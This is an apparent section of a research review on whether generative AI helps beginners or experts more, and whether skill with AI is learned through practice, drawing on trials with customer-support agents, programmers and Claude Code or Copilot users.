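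The scores also converged for a different reason than in customer support. Most participants with ChatGPT handed in its writing. A third submitted its first answer unedited. Another 53% said they had edited it, but they worked for only about three minutes on average after pasting the text in, and longer editing did not lead to better grades. Their work scored no higher than raw ChatGPT output. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that good habits spread from strong writers to weak ones.

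The evidence on programmers covers real work over longer periods. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials with 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. The companies gave randomly chosen developers early access to GitHub Copilot between September 2022 and December 2023, which at the time mainly completed lines of code as a developer typed. The researchers counted pull requests, which are finished pieces of code that a developer submits for review.

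Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests, but the margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%. Only Microsoft provided data on seniority and past output:

| Microsoft developers divided by | Gain in the lower half | Gain in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the company | 39% | 13% |
| Job level | 40% | 7% |
| Earlier output | 33% | 24% |

In all three comparisons, the less experienced or less productive developers gained more, but none of the differences is statistically significant. Even the largest gap, by job level, would arise about 13% of the time if Copilot helped everyone equally. Cui and colleagues also compared developers who had been offered Copilot, whether or not they used it, with those who had not. By that measure, junior developers completed 13% more pull requests and senior developers 8% fewer, and the difference was significant. But that measure combines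 the tool's benefit with people's willingness to try it, and the two methods give conflicting results on whether senior developers gained at all.

The lower half was not made up of novices either. The cutoff for time at the company was somewhere between two and four years, and a programmer with ten years of experience could have joined a month earlier. These trials support the view that AI helps beginners most, but much less strongly than the customer-support study does.

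### Whether newer trials repeat the pattern

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger randomised trial in customer service. The trial ran at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba in January and February 2024, so the technology it tested is older than the paper. All 5,940 agents had been in the job for less than a year. A randomly chosen 49% of them received an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution.

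Access to the assistant raised customer ratings by an average of only 0.04 points on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by an estimated 0.81 points for the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, but fell by 0.28 points for the top fifth. Slightly more of the top agents' customers also came back with the same problem within three days, though these agents still had better ratings than the bottom ones. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the top agents' routine, since those who used it spent more time in other customers' chats and replied more slowly.

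The gap narrowed in customers' ratings of the service but not in how often agents solved the problem. Repeat contacts did not fall for any group. The assistant could help an agent explain a refund rule sooner, but not approve a refund the rules forbade.

The size of the effect on the weakest agents also calls for caution. The researchers grouped agents by their ratings in the month before the trial, and people selected for a bad month usually do better afterwards. Among agents with the assistant, the bottom group's average rating rose by 0.80 points, almost exactly the estimated effect of 0.81. This implies similar agents without the assistant hardly improved, which would be surprising. Some of the apparent narrowing of the gap between weaker and stronger agents may therefore have happened without the assistant.

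Cruces and colleagues tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, between September and November 2025. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina several sources of information and an email from a boss about a business problem, then asked them to write a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an AI assistant. The researchers compared people who had completed more than half of a degree or other course after secondary school with people who had completed less or none.

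Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group (a standard deviation measures how spread out scores are). With AI, the gap was 0.14, about three-quarters smaller. The less educated group improved by 1.24 standard deviations with AI and the more educated group by 0.83, so less educated people with AI did considerably better than more educated people without it.

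Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, so they kept a small part of their gain. They still scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than the more educated participants who had used it. The assistant narrowed the gap between the two education groups far more in what they could produce than in what they could explain on their own.

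This trial repeats the pattern for education, but not necessarily for job experience or subject knowledge. The researchers chose a task that needed no specialist knowledge, so a domain expert could add little that a careful reader could not find in the materials.

Other trials have had mixed results. Imas describes a 2025 experiment with 776 Procter & Gamble employees in which AI reduced the difference between technical and commercial specialists, whose ideas became more balanced. In a 2024 trial at Google, AI cut the time developers needed for a task by 21%, and the more experienced developers benefited more. *No Great Equalizer* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2023) was an early challenge to the idea that AI helps beginners most, based on an experiment with working-age people in the UK. But according to Cruces and colleagues, more and less educated people in that sample performed equally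 well without AI, so AI had no education gap to close.

The experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group and the trial with experienced open-source developers add evidence on when experts gain less from AI, or even lose. AI has continued to narrow the gap between beginners and experts since the first generation of chatbots, but the newest clear case concerns education and a single short task.

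### What the trials have in common

In all of these studies, people worked on tasks that someone else had chosen, either a customer's problem or a researcher's brief. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, points out that such experiments hold the set of tasks fixed and compare people doing the same work. They provide little evidence about junior and senior workers who normally do different tasks, or about cases where AI replaces a worker altogether. If a senior lawyer uses AI to do work that used to go to a junior, the junior may lose out even if AI would have helped the junior more on any given document.

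The tasks also suited the tools. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that theirs called for clear, fairly generic writing, could be explained in a short prompt, and required neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company. Some participants who didn't use ChatGPT in their own jobs said this was because their work required company-specific knowledge. The customer-support company also had a large archive of chats with known outcomes, from which a model could learn what good agents do, and few workplaces have a comparable record of their best workers' judgement.

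A smaller gap in output doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in pay, either. According to UX Tigers, a newsletter on design, researchers at UCLA analysed 2.26 million contracts on the freelance marketplace Upwork and found that clients now give less weight to credentials and reputation when hiring, and more to price. That fits the view that AI has made freelancers' work more alike, but the effect may be to lower pay for strong freelancers rather than raise it for weak ones. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, agreed that less experienced and weaker workers tend to benefit most on individual tasks, but warned that these gains don't automatically raise wages.

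Most of the evidence also comes from early tools, such as GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and the first versions of Copilot, that suggested text for a person to accept or reject. Unlike current agents such as Claude Code, they could not take over a long job. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used an AI agent for a realistic data analysis and talked through what they were doing. Expertise made less difference to whether their results looked complete than to whether the results were valid and they could defend them. The study is small and did not compare people with and without AI, but it suggests that a grader who looks only at the finished product could underestimate the gap between experts and beginners.

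## The view that AI rewards people who know the subject

In this view, the more people already know about a subject, the more they gain from using AI. In the trials that favour beginners, someone else chose the task and usually supplied the material for it. Outside a trial, people have to decide what to ask for, explain it and judge the answer, and knowing the subject makes all of this easier.

The claim can mean that domain experts get better results with AI than domain novices do, or that AI improves experts' results more than novices'. Suppose AI raises a novice's success rate from 0% to 15% and an expert's from 25% to 33%. The expert still succeeds more often, but the novice has gained more. Anthropic's study of Claude Code, the largest on this question, measures only people's results with AI, so evidence about gains has to come from elsewhere.

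### Who decides what in a Claude Code session

Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It left out sessions with no back-and-forth, since many of those belong to automated systems. Writing, fixing or testing code and directing other agents made up 56% of the sessions. In the rest, people ran and configured software (17%), explored existing code or planned changes (14%), or produced analysis and prose (13%).

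Anthropic had a model read each transcript, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). For example, a shop owner might decide that customers can return goods within 30 days and leave Claude to work out where in the website's code that rule belongs.

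A typical session had about four rounds, each starting with a prompt from the user. Claude took an average of about 10 actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about 8 when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The model also rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked Claude to check, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around. It rated users as novices if they gave generic instructions that implied no knowledge of the subject, and as experts if their request showed deep knowledge of the codebase. Each rating applies to a single session, so the same person can be rated a novice in one session and an expert in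 another.

Claude did more per prompt for people who seemed to know more. In a typical novice session, each prompt produced about 5 actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in an expert session. Anthropic found a gap in every kind of work and at every level of task value.

But much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the task's estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale went with 9% more actions and 13% more words. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41% more actions and 63% more words. In the raw figures, experts got 2.4 times as many actions and more than 5 times as many words as novices.

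The adjusted figures could be too low, because knowledge may lead people to take on more valuable tasks, and adjusting for task value removes that benefit. A long chain of actions may also be a bad sign, since Claude could be repeating steps without making progress.

### How the sessions ended

Anthropic then compared how often sessions succeeded, excluding the 7.7% that had no clear goal. It matched sessions by kind of work, value, month, subject and whether the user had a software job. A session "hit trouble" if its transcript showed clear evidence of a problem, such as an error, a failed test, repeated attempts at the same thing or a frustrated user.

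| Outcome | Novice sessions | Sessions with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

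Even experts reached verified success only about a third of the time, but some of their other sessions may also have succeeded. Verified success requires hard evidence, and a session in which Claude correctly explains how a program works, for example, may leave none.

Most of the benefit of knowing the subject comes in the step from novice to intermediate. The rate of verified success is at least 13 percentage points higher in intermediate sessions than in novice ones, while the rates for all levels from intermediate to expert are within 5 points of one another. By this measure, a bookkeeper with a working grasp of month-end accounts would get most of the benefit that a specialist gets.

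The curve may flatten partly because of how Anthropic measured success. More than 90% of intermediate sessions at least partly succeed, which leaves experts little room to do better. Experts may also bring harder problems. Anthropic tried to allow for this by comparing tasks of similar value, but it estimated value from what freelancers charge for similar jobs, and it calls these estimates coarse.

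The recovery figures are harder to interpret because, as Anthropic warns, novices may be getting stuck on routine problems and experts on hard ones. Experts ran into trouble less often, and their troubled sessions had about twice the average value of novices'. Harder problems should be more difficult to recover from, so any difference in difficulty that remains after the adjustments probably makes the experts' advantage look smaller than it is.

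Anthropic also defined "abandoned" narrowly, as a troubled session that failed and in which nobody had written any code. A session in which a user spent an hour trying to configure a server without success could count as abandoned, even if the user never gave up. The comparison within each kind of work reduces this problem, and novices' sessions still counted as abandoned about three times as often as everyone else's.

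### Knowing the subject and knowing how to code

Programming experience mattered less than these ratings did. Anthropic's model inferred the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, using signs such as file names, documents and vocabulary. It had instructions not to treat coding itself as a sign that someone was a programmer, so a lawyer who builds a script to find contracts with missing clauses counts as a lawyer.

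In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The two groups were almost level on at least partial success, at 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of the software group on verified success. Software workers and everyone else both improved over the seven months, but the gap between them stayed at five points.

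Anthropic concludes that knowing a subject well matters more than being able to write code. The gap between occupations is less than half the gap between novice and intermediate sessions, but it may be small partly for other reasons. Lawyers who install a coding agent are probably more technical than most lawyers, and they may attempt simpler programs than engineers do.

Knowledge of programming still counts, although the conclusion is also easy to misread as meaning otherwise. Software workers are the largest occupational group in the data, and when an engineer repairs a database, the subject of the task is software, so a good part of the "domain expertise" in this study must be expertise in programming. The figures suggest that a person whose task is about contracts or accounts can succeed without it.

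### Why knowledge helps

Knowledge can help before the AI starts work, because someone has to choose a worthwhile task and a sensible approach. Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied this among users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of the study, reports that developers with more work experience were more likely to ask the agent for a plan before asking for code, though only by 1.6 percentage points for every 6.6 additional years of experience. Developers who planned first accepted more of the agent's code.

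The newsletter says that more experienced developers asked for planning more often and for explanations of code slightly less often. LeadDev, a news site for software managers, agrees about planning but reports that they also asked for interpretation more often.

In *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs*, Ma, Koedinger and Wu (2026) found a similar difference in timing among graduate students who used Google's Gemini for data analysis. They split the students at the median for self-rated technical experience. Among the less experienced half, 64% of requests for a plan or an improvement came when the student was already having difficulty, compared with 43% among the more experienced half. Both halves used AI about equally often, in around 36% of their steps.

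The user then has to tell the AI what the task requires. Much of what people know about their work is tacit, meaning they have never written it down, so only someone who has that knowledge can supply it. For instance, a team may avoid a software library because it once caused an outage, and no agent can find that out from the code. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) reports that Kumar and colleagues watched 19 developers work with Cursor and found that the agent's lack of tacit knowledge was the main barrier to using it well.

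In Ma and colleagues' study, students with both more technical experience and high grades also wrote prompts with twice as many useful features, such as clear instructions and relevant context. Weaker prompts included "fix it" and pasted results with no request.

Someone then has to judge the AI's output. When Anthropic interviewed people about how they evaluate Claude's work, the most common obstacle was not knowing enough about the subject. Anthropic had expected it to be lack of time. One interviewee watched gardening videos to learn enough to assess Claude's advice, so the difficulty is not confined to programming. Experienced programmers seem to take this checking seriously. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 67 of 99 survey respondents mentioned qualities they wanted to preserve in their code when they used agents, especially correctness and readability.

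Finally, knowledge helps people recover from the AI's mistakes. Ma and colleagues describe students who ran into the same error while analysing a table of video games. Gemini had written code that referred to nonexistent columns, partly because it had no access to the table's column names. One experienced student told it that the column was called "current_players", but the error came back. The student then realised the real name was "#current_players", told Gemini to use that, and got working code.

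A novice with the same kind of error told Gemini not to use columns that did not exist. When that failed, the novice tried other wordings, then switched to a different question, hit the error again and gave up. Both students knew Gemini was wrong, but the experienced one worked out which fact it was missing, while the novice only repeated that the answer was bad.

This mistake is already dated, because an agent such as Claude Code can open the file and read the column names itself. Better tools will remove some of the errors that stop novices, but they are less likely to remove errors that come from not knowing something nobody has written down, such as which of two conflicting sales figures the finance department trusts.

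### Whether smooth sessions only look expert

Anthropic's study uses the same transcript to rate the user's knowledge and to judge whether the session succeeded, which weakens its conclusion. If Claude happens to get everything right, it has little reason to correct the user, and the user's few short instructions may look confident. If Claude keeps failing, the user may end up just typing "still broken", which looks like vague direction. Success could then be producing the high ratings, whereas Anthropic's explanation requires the user's knowledge to produce the success.

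Verified success overlaps even more directly with the expertise rating. The rating is based partly on what the user asks Claude to check, and a passing test is one sign of verified success. A user who asks Claude to run tests can therefore score higher on both, even if the code is no better than anyone else's.

This overlap probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because novices also trailed by about 14 points in reaching at least partial success, which a session can do without any such evidence. The rating can also err in the other direction. Users look expert when they correct Claude, which they can do only after it has made a mistake, so some difficult sessions will get high expertise ratings.

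The sessions that ran into problems offer a partial test, because none of them went smoothly throughout. Novices still did much worse in them. But the model that rated the users had access to how each session ended, and a good ending may have made the user seem more capable.

Anthropic also used the automatic records of code changes and checked its labels against those of a stronger model, which agreed in most cases. Neither check removes the problem, because a stronger model that reads the same transcript can make the same mistake. It would be more convincing to rate people from their first prompt alone, before anything has gone right or wrong, or to test their knowledge outside the session.

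The adjustments also don't rule out a selection effect, because careful, clever people may both know more about the subject and get better results for other reasons. Anthropic rates individual sessions, so it could compare the same engineer's work in familiar and unfamiliar programming languages. If the gap remained, general ability could not explain it.

### Tests with separate measures of knowledge and results

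The student study avoids the circularity because the students rated their own experience in a survey and teaching assistants graded their work. It took place in spring 2025 in a course on data science for product managers. The 36 students came from fields as different as computer science, journalism and music.

The students first did a set of tasks in class, with about 15 minutes for each. Without AI, students with more technical experience scored significantly higher. With AI, scores did not differ significantly by experience, which fits the view that AI helps beginners most.

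The result changed when the students had two weeks for each assignment. Everyone could use Gemini, and grades were about 6 points higher for each additional unit of technical experience on the researchers' scale. Familiarity with AI did not predict grades. AI may let anyone produce a decent first attempt in 15 minutes, while people who know the subject can use the extra time to improve it.

This is evidence that knowledge still matters when everyone has AI, but not that AI makes it matter more. Nobody did the long assignments without AI, so the gap might have been wider without it. The sample is also small, and the result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.041, against 0.05). In the short tasks, a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group this size.

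Sarkar's dataset is much larger, covering 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations. According to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, developers accepted the agent's code 6% more often for every 6.6 additional years of work experience, and the pattern remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. But acceptance is a weak measure of quality. Designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers, and they are unlikely to be better judges of code. They may have asked for simpler things or checked the code less closely.

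In the same study, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that already used Cursor with 8 that did not. Once the agent became the default way to generate code, the first group merged 39% more code changes per week, and the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise significantly. The 39% figure is an average for whole organisations, so it doesn't show whether senior developers gained more than junior ones.

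Sarkar found that less experienced developers accepted more suggestions from autocomplete, which works like the early Copilot, while more experienced developers accepted more from the agent. Autocomplete helps someone who is already carrying out a task, whereas the user of an agent has to define the task and assess the result. This could explain why junior developers benefited more in the early Copilot trials, while people who know the subject do better in the Claude Code data.

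Cursor's users have since moved towards harder work. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, a post by Melas-Kyriazi on Cursor's website, describes a later study in which the company and Sarkar followed developers at 500 firms from July 2025 to March 2026. Highly complex requests rose by 68% and simple ones by 22%. This shift would favour experts if complex requests depend more on the user's knowledge. But requests about architecture rose by 52% and those about code review by 51%, not much more than the 44% rise in messages per user, so the mix of tasks may have changed less than these figures suggest.

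*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence on gains, as opposed to results. The researchers studied public code from 2019 to the end of 2024 on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. Since developers rarely label AI-written code, the researchers trained a program to detect it. Most of their human examples were functions (self-contained blocks of code) written in Python in 2018, before capable AI models existed. To make matching AI examples, they had one model describe each function in English and another write new code from the description. On code not used in its training, the detector scored 0.96, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

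The researchers then compared each American developer's output with the same developer's output in other quarters, and adjusted for trends that affected everyone. This removes fixed differences in talent between developers, which Anthropic's comparison could not do. Developers who went from using no AI to using it for 29% of their code, the US average at the end of 2024, made 3.6% more commits (saved sets of changes). The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, while the researchers found no statistically significant increase for early-career developers.

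People who had just joined GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, while those who had been there longest used it for 27%, so junior developers did not fall behind because they avoided the tools. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. That fits the account of why knowledge helps, but the study did not measure how well anyone spotted mistakes.

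A comparison of the same person over time can still mislead. Someone who starts a new project may write more code and use more AI in the same quarter, even if the AI did not cause the extra output. The study also counts commits without assessing the quality of the code, and commits can be trivial or wrong. Years in a job or on GitHub are only a rough guide to how much someone knows about a particular task.

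These results conflict with those of Cui and colleagues, whose trials at Microsoft and two other companies pointed to larger gains for less experienced developers. The difference between autocomplete and agents can't fully explain the conflict. Cursor released its agent in November 2024, so nearly all the GitHub data come from the period when developers used autocomplete and chat, and senior developers gained more even then.

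The setting may matter more, because developers in the company trials did work for an employer, while many of those on GitHub choose what to build, which gives people with more knowledge more ways to use what they know. The trials also tested the effect of getting a tool, while the GitHub study tested the effect of using AI for more of one's code. The trials are stronger evidence that AI caused the gains, because access to the tool was random, but they leave open whether junior developers really gained more.

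People who know their own subject well also use AI to work outside it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked engineers what they had done in the past month only because they had a coding agent. Of the 44 substantive answers, 36% described work in an unfamiliar codebase, programming language or area. One engineer had fixed a bug in a system they knew nothing about. Senior developers on GitHub also tried more new combinations of software libraries as they used more AI, but early-career developers did not.

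General programming knowledge may therefore carry over to unfamiliar code, even though Anthropic would rate an engineer as a beginner in a new language. That engineer will probably succeed less often than a specialist using the same agent. But the specialist could have done the job without AI, while the engineer might never have attempted it, so the engineer may still gain more from AI despite knowing less about the task.

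## The view that using AI well is a skill learned by practice

An engineer who uses an agent to fix a bug in unfamiliar code may still know a lot about agents. If that knowledge is a skill in itself, people could develop it simply by using AI. They would learn how much background a chatbot needs, when to ask for another attempt and when to distrust a fluent answer.

Thu and Kocaballi (2025), in *From Prompting to Partnering*, interviewed eight everyday ChatGPT users. Most said they had begun with short, direct questions and later found that adding context and revising their requests got them better answers. One who often asked about code had learned to specify the programming language and how the code should be structured. Eight people's recollections are weak evidence, but they illustrate what practice might teach.

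The view is that skill with AI is separate from knowledge of the subject and that this skill improves with practice. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

### How much more often experienced users succeed

The best-known evidence for learning by practice comes from the March 2026 edition of Anthropic's index. According to Business Data Solutions, Claude judged 66.7% of new users' conversations successful, compared with 73.1% of experienced users'. The experienced users' rate is 6.4 percentage points, or 9.6%, higher, which matches the "10% higher" in Anthropic's summary.

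Anthropic then used regression, a statistical method that compares groups while holding other differences fixed, and added more controls at each step:

| What the comparison holds fixed | Experienced users' lead in judged success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 5 points |
| The narrow task | About 3 points |
| The narrow task, the model, the purpose of the conversation and the country | About 4 points |

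The headline figure of "10% higher" is the gap before any adjustment. Anthropic adds that the choice of tasks and the user's country don't explain the association, and most of it remains after the controls. But the remaining lead of 4 points is only about 6% of the new users' rate, so the headline overstates the part that practice could explain.

An invented example shows how the choice of tasks can produce part of a gap. Suppose there are only two tasks, and Claude does better at task A than at task B:

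| | Experienced users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Success on task A | 80% | 77% |
| Success on task B | 60% | 57% |
| Share of conversations about task A | 60% | 50% |
| Overall success | 72% | 67% |

Experienced users' success rate is 5 percentage points higher than new users' overall, but only 3 points higher on each task. If experienced users had divided their conversations evenly across tasks, as new users do, they would have succeeded 70% of the time. The other 2 points come from bringing Claude more of the task it does well.

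The fall from 5 points to 3 in Anthropic's data therefore means that experienced users bring slightly more of the tasks that tend to succeed. This is a little surprising, because their prompts take more schooling to understand, and Anthropic found in January that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Experienced users may also bring harder versions of the same task. For example, valuing a small shop and valuing a multinational can both count as corporate financial analysis. If they do bring harder versions, the 3-point lead understates their advantage.

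The lead rises to 4 points when Anthropic also holds the model, purpose and country fixed. This can happen if experienced users more often work under conditions that make success less likely, for example if work requests are harder than personal requests of the same kind. Holding the model fixed may also remove part of the skill Anthropic wants to measure. Paying users chose Opus, Anthropic's most capable class of model, for 55% of computing tasks and 45% of educational ones, so many people seem to match the model to the task. If practice makes them better at this, the 4-point estimate leaves out that benefit.

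None of these controls addresses the use of a model to judge success. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to classify whether users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot had completed their tasks, and compared its labels with those of two people. The two people agreed on only 62% of the sample. The model's labels matched one person's on 52% and the other's on 39%, although Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement would be 72% and 81% on a typical mix of conversations. When they ran the same test on the public WildChat data, most conversations that the model labeled incomplete had no concrete task, as when someone typed only "Hi".

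Anthropic used a different model and a different question, but its measure could have a similar bias. Experienced users who state their aims clearly may get credit for that clarity even when the answers they receive are no better. Clear requests are probably part of using AI well, but they don't guarantee a correct answer.

### What experienced users do differently

Experienced users also work with Claude in a different way, which gives the learning account a possible mechanism. They give fewer one-shot instructions and do more revising, checking and learning:

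| Type of interaction | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1% | 29.4% |
| Feedback loop | 11.7% | 12.1% |
| Task iteration | 24.5% | 28.2% |
| Validation | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Learning | 21.3% | 24.7% |

In total, automation makes up about 50% of new users' conversations and 42% of experienced users'. Anthropic had guessed the year before that sophisticated users would automate more, and it acknowledges that these figures are evidence against this.

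The difference in style may come partly from the tasks. A question about last night's score needs one instruction, while a manuscript tends to need several rounds of revision, and experienced users bring more manuscripts. The table doesn't adjust for this. It also doesn't show that revision leads to success, since people may revise more when the answer is promising.

Experienced users' work is also slightly more varied. The ten most common tasks account for 20.7% of their conversations, compared with 22.2% of new users'. These figures describe each group as a whole, so they don't show that individuals try more kinds of task as they gain experience. A group of specialists who each do one unusual task would also look varied.

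*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asks for approval before each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750 sessions.

More practised users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Anthropic concludes that newcomers check each step in advance, while practised users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong.

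This is compatible with the results for chat. Turning off approvals removes the requests for permission but doesn't make a session directive, because a programmer can let Claude edit 20 files in a row and then stop it to correct the approach. In both products, people with more practice respond more to what Claude has done. Anthropic's earlier guess was partly right about agents, because practised users let them carry out more steps alone.

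The Claude Code figures measure how much people used the tool, not how long they had been using it. Everyone in them signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study was published on 18 February 2026, so all of them would count as new users under Anthropic's six-month rule. Reaching 750 sessions in those five months would take about five a day, and people who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start.

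Giving an agent more freedom is also not a skill in itself, because a careless user can do it too. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This shows that more autonomy can go with better results, but Anthropic released a stronger model during that period, so the improvement could have come from better software, more skilled users, or both.

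### Early adopters and people who leave

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the March findings as evidence that getting good results from AI is a skill that improves with practice. Anthropic considers learning by practice only one possible explanation. It says early adopters may also differ from later users, and people who get poor results may stop using AI.

People who signed up early may have been better at using Claude from their first day, for example because they were good at explaining what they wanted. The controls account for differences in task and country, but not for this advantage.

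The studies behind two rival explanations may be measuring the same advantage. The tenure regression doesn't control for subject knowledge, and Anthropic's comparison of domain experts and novices in Claude Code didn't control for tenure. If early adopters also know their subjects better, each study's estimate will include some of the other factor's effect. In the course that Ma and colleagues studied, only technical experience predicted grades, but the class was too small to rule out a modest benefit from familiarity with AI.

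Drop-outs can create a gap between experienced users and newcomers even if nobody learns. Suppose, in another invented example, that half of the people who join succeed 80% of the time and the other half 56%, so newcomers average 68%. If half of the weaker group gives up within six months, the people who remain average 72%. Experienced users then lead by 4 points, the same as in Anthropic's final estimate, although no individual has improved.

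The example works only if people differ greatly and many of them leave, and Anthropic hasn't published the figures that would show whether either is realistic. Weaker users also may not leave more often than stronger ones, since someone who got exactly what they wanted from a single project may have no reason to come back.

The data are consistent with practice having no effect. The true effect could also be larger than 4 points, because some of Anthropic's new users have already practised on other chatbots.

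### Following the same people over time

Hicke and Tomlinson avoided the problem of comparing different people by tracking 11,905 individual Bing Copilot users between April and September 2024. To get mostly new users, they left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months. They chose people with very different levels of use, from a single active day to more than 50. They divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

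People barely changed. The length of their sentences, which Hicke and Tomlinson use as a rough measure of complexity, increased by 6% to 10%, and their task completion rate rose by only 0% to 2%. The number of purposes and subjects they brought fell by about 10% to 30%, so they were settling into habits more than discovering new uses.

Differences between people were roughly ten times as large as these changes. Users active on at least 26 days completed more of their tasks than those active on 10 days or fewer, with a gap of 19 percentage points for summaries. The heavy users had already stood out in their earliest conversations, so they had not simply improved through use. Comparing the two groups at a single point in time could have made this head start look like learning.

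Copilot's users as a group changed because new people with different habits arrived. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while requests to generate text rose from 6% to 12%. Later Copilot users thus brought more demanding work than earlier ones, whereas Claude's newcomers bring more casual requests.

These results are the strongest evidence against learning by practice, but they come from an older and simpler setting. About half of Copilot's tasks were still lookups at the end of the period, and there is little to learn about looking up facts such as opening times. The study covered at most six months, while Anthropic's experienced users have all had Claude for longer. It could also miss quick learning, because the first quarter of a 40-day record is ten days, so anything someone learned in the first week would count as part of their starting level.

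The unreliable completion labels are a weaker explanation. Errors in the labels could hide small improvements, but the same labels showed large differences between light and heavy users, so they should also have shown any large improvement in individuals.

People may do most of their experimenting in the first few chats. In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analyzed about 140,000 WildChat sessions from 7,955 users, separating what users asked for from how they phrased it. The phrasing settled within a handful of sessions, even though the requests remained varied. Wording from the earliest sessions was far more likely than other wording to reappear later.

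People who varied their wording more at first kept using the chatbot for longer. Experimenting may have helped them find something useful, or curious people may both experiment more and stay longer. When users switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they started to vary their wording again. Zhu and colleagues did not measure whether varying the wording improved the answers, and WildChat identifies people only by their IP address, which several people can share.

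If habits form this quickly, time since sign-up is a poor measure of practice. Someone who spends a year repeating the first kind of request that worked has probably learned less than someone who spends a month trying new approaches.

Anthropic expects to separate these explanations better as it collects more data. It could follow people from their first conversation, including those who later left, and compare each person's early and late success on similar tasks. If early adopters were already more successful in their first month, that would suggest the gap reflects who they were before they had much practice. Drop-outs would explain part of the gap if the people who left had been doing worse than those who stayed.

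Even such a study would have to account for improvements in Claude itself, which could raise everyone's success rate. It could do this by comparing people who started at different times but used the same model in the same week. The early starters might still differ from the others in ways besides experience. An experiment that gave randomly chosen people a few months' head start would avoid that problem.

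### Measuring skill with AI separately

Experiments have made more progress on whether skill with AI exists at all. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and others with help from either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

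The researchers estimated how hard each question was and how able each person was, both alone and with AI. They then tested whether a single ability could explain both sets of answers. A model with two abilities was clearly better at predicting answers it had not been fitted to, so some people did better with AI than their solo performance would suggest, and others did worse.

People answered 55.5% of questions correctly on their own. GPT-4o raised the success rate by an estimated 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, although Llama alone got only 39% right. People also improved on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself, so copying its answers can't explain the whole gain. Those who worked well with AI on questions it could solve also tended to work well with it on questions it couldn't, with a correlation of 0.80.

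It is less certain how separate the two abilities are. The correlation between ability working alone and ability working with AI was 0.34, so each predicts only about 12% of the variation in the other (the square of the correlation). But that estimate is rough because most participants answered only three questions alone. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64, which raises the share to 41%. Even at the top of the margin of error, 0.79, ability working alone would leave about 38% of the variation in ability with AI unpredicted.

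To learn what good users do, Riedl and Weidmann also had language models rate how much each person's prompts took account of what information the AI had and what it could do. For example, a student might tell a chatbot which definition the course uses, because the chatbot lacks that information. People with higher ratings did better with AI but not detectably better alone. Their prompts also got better replies, even after the researchers adjusted for prompt length, number of turns and some surface features of the writing.

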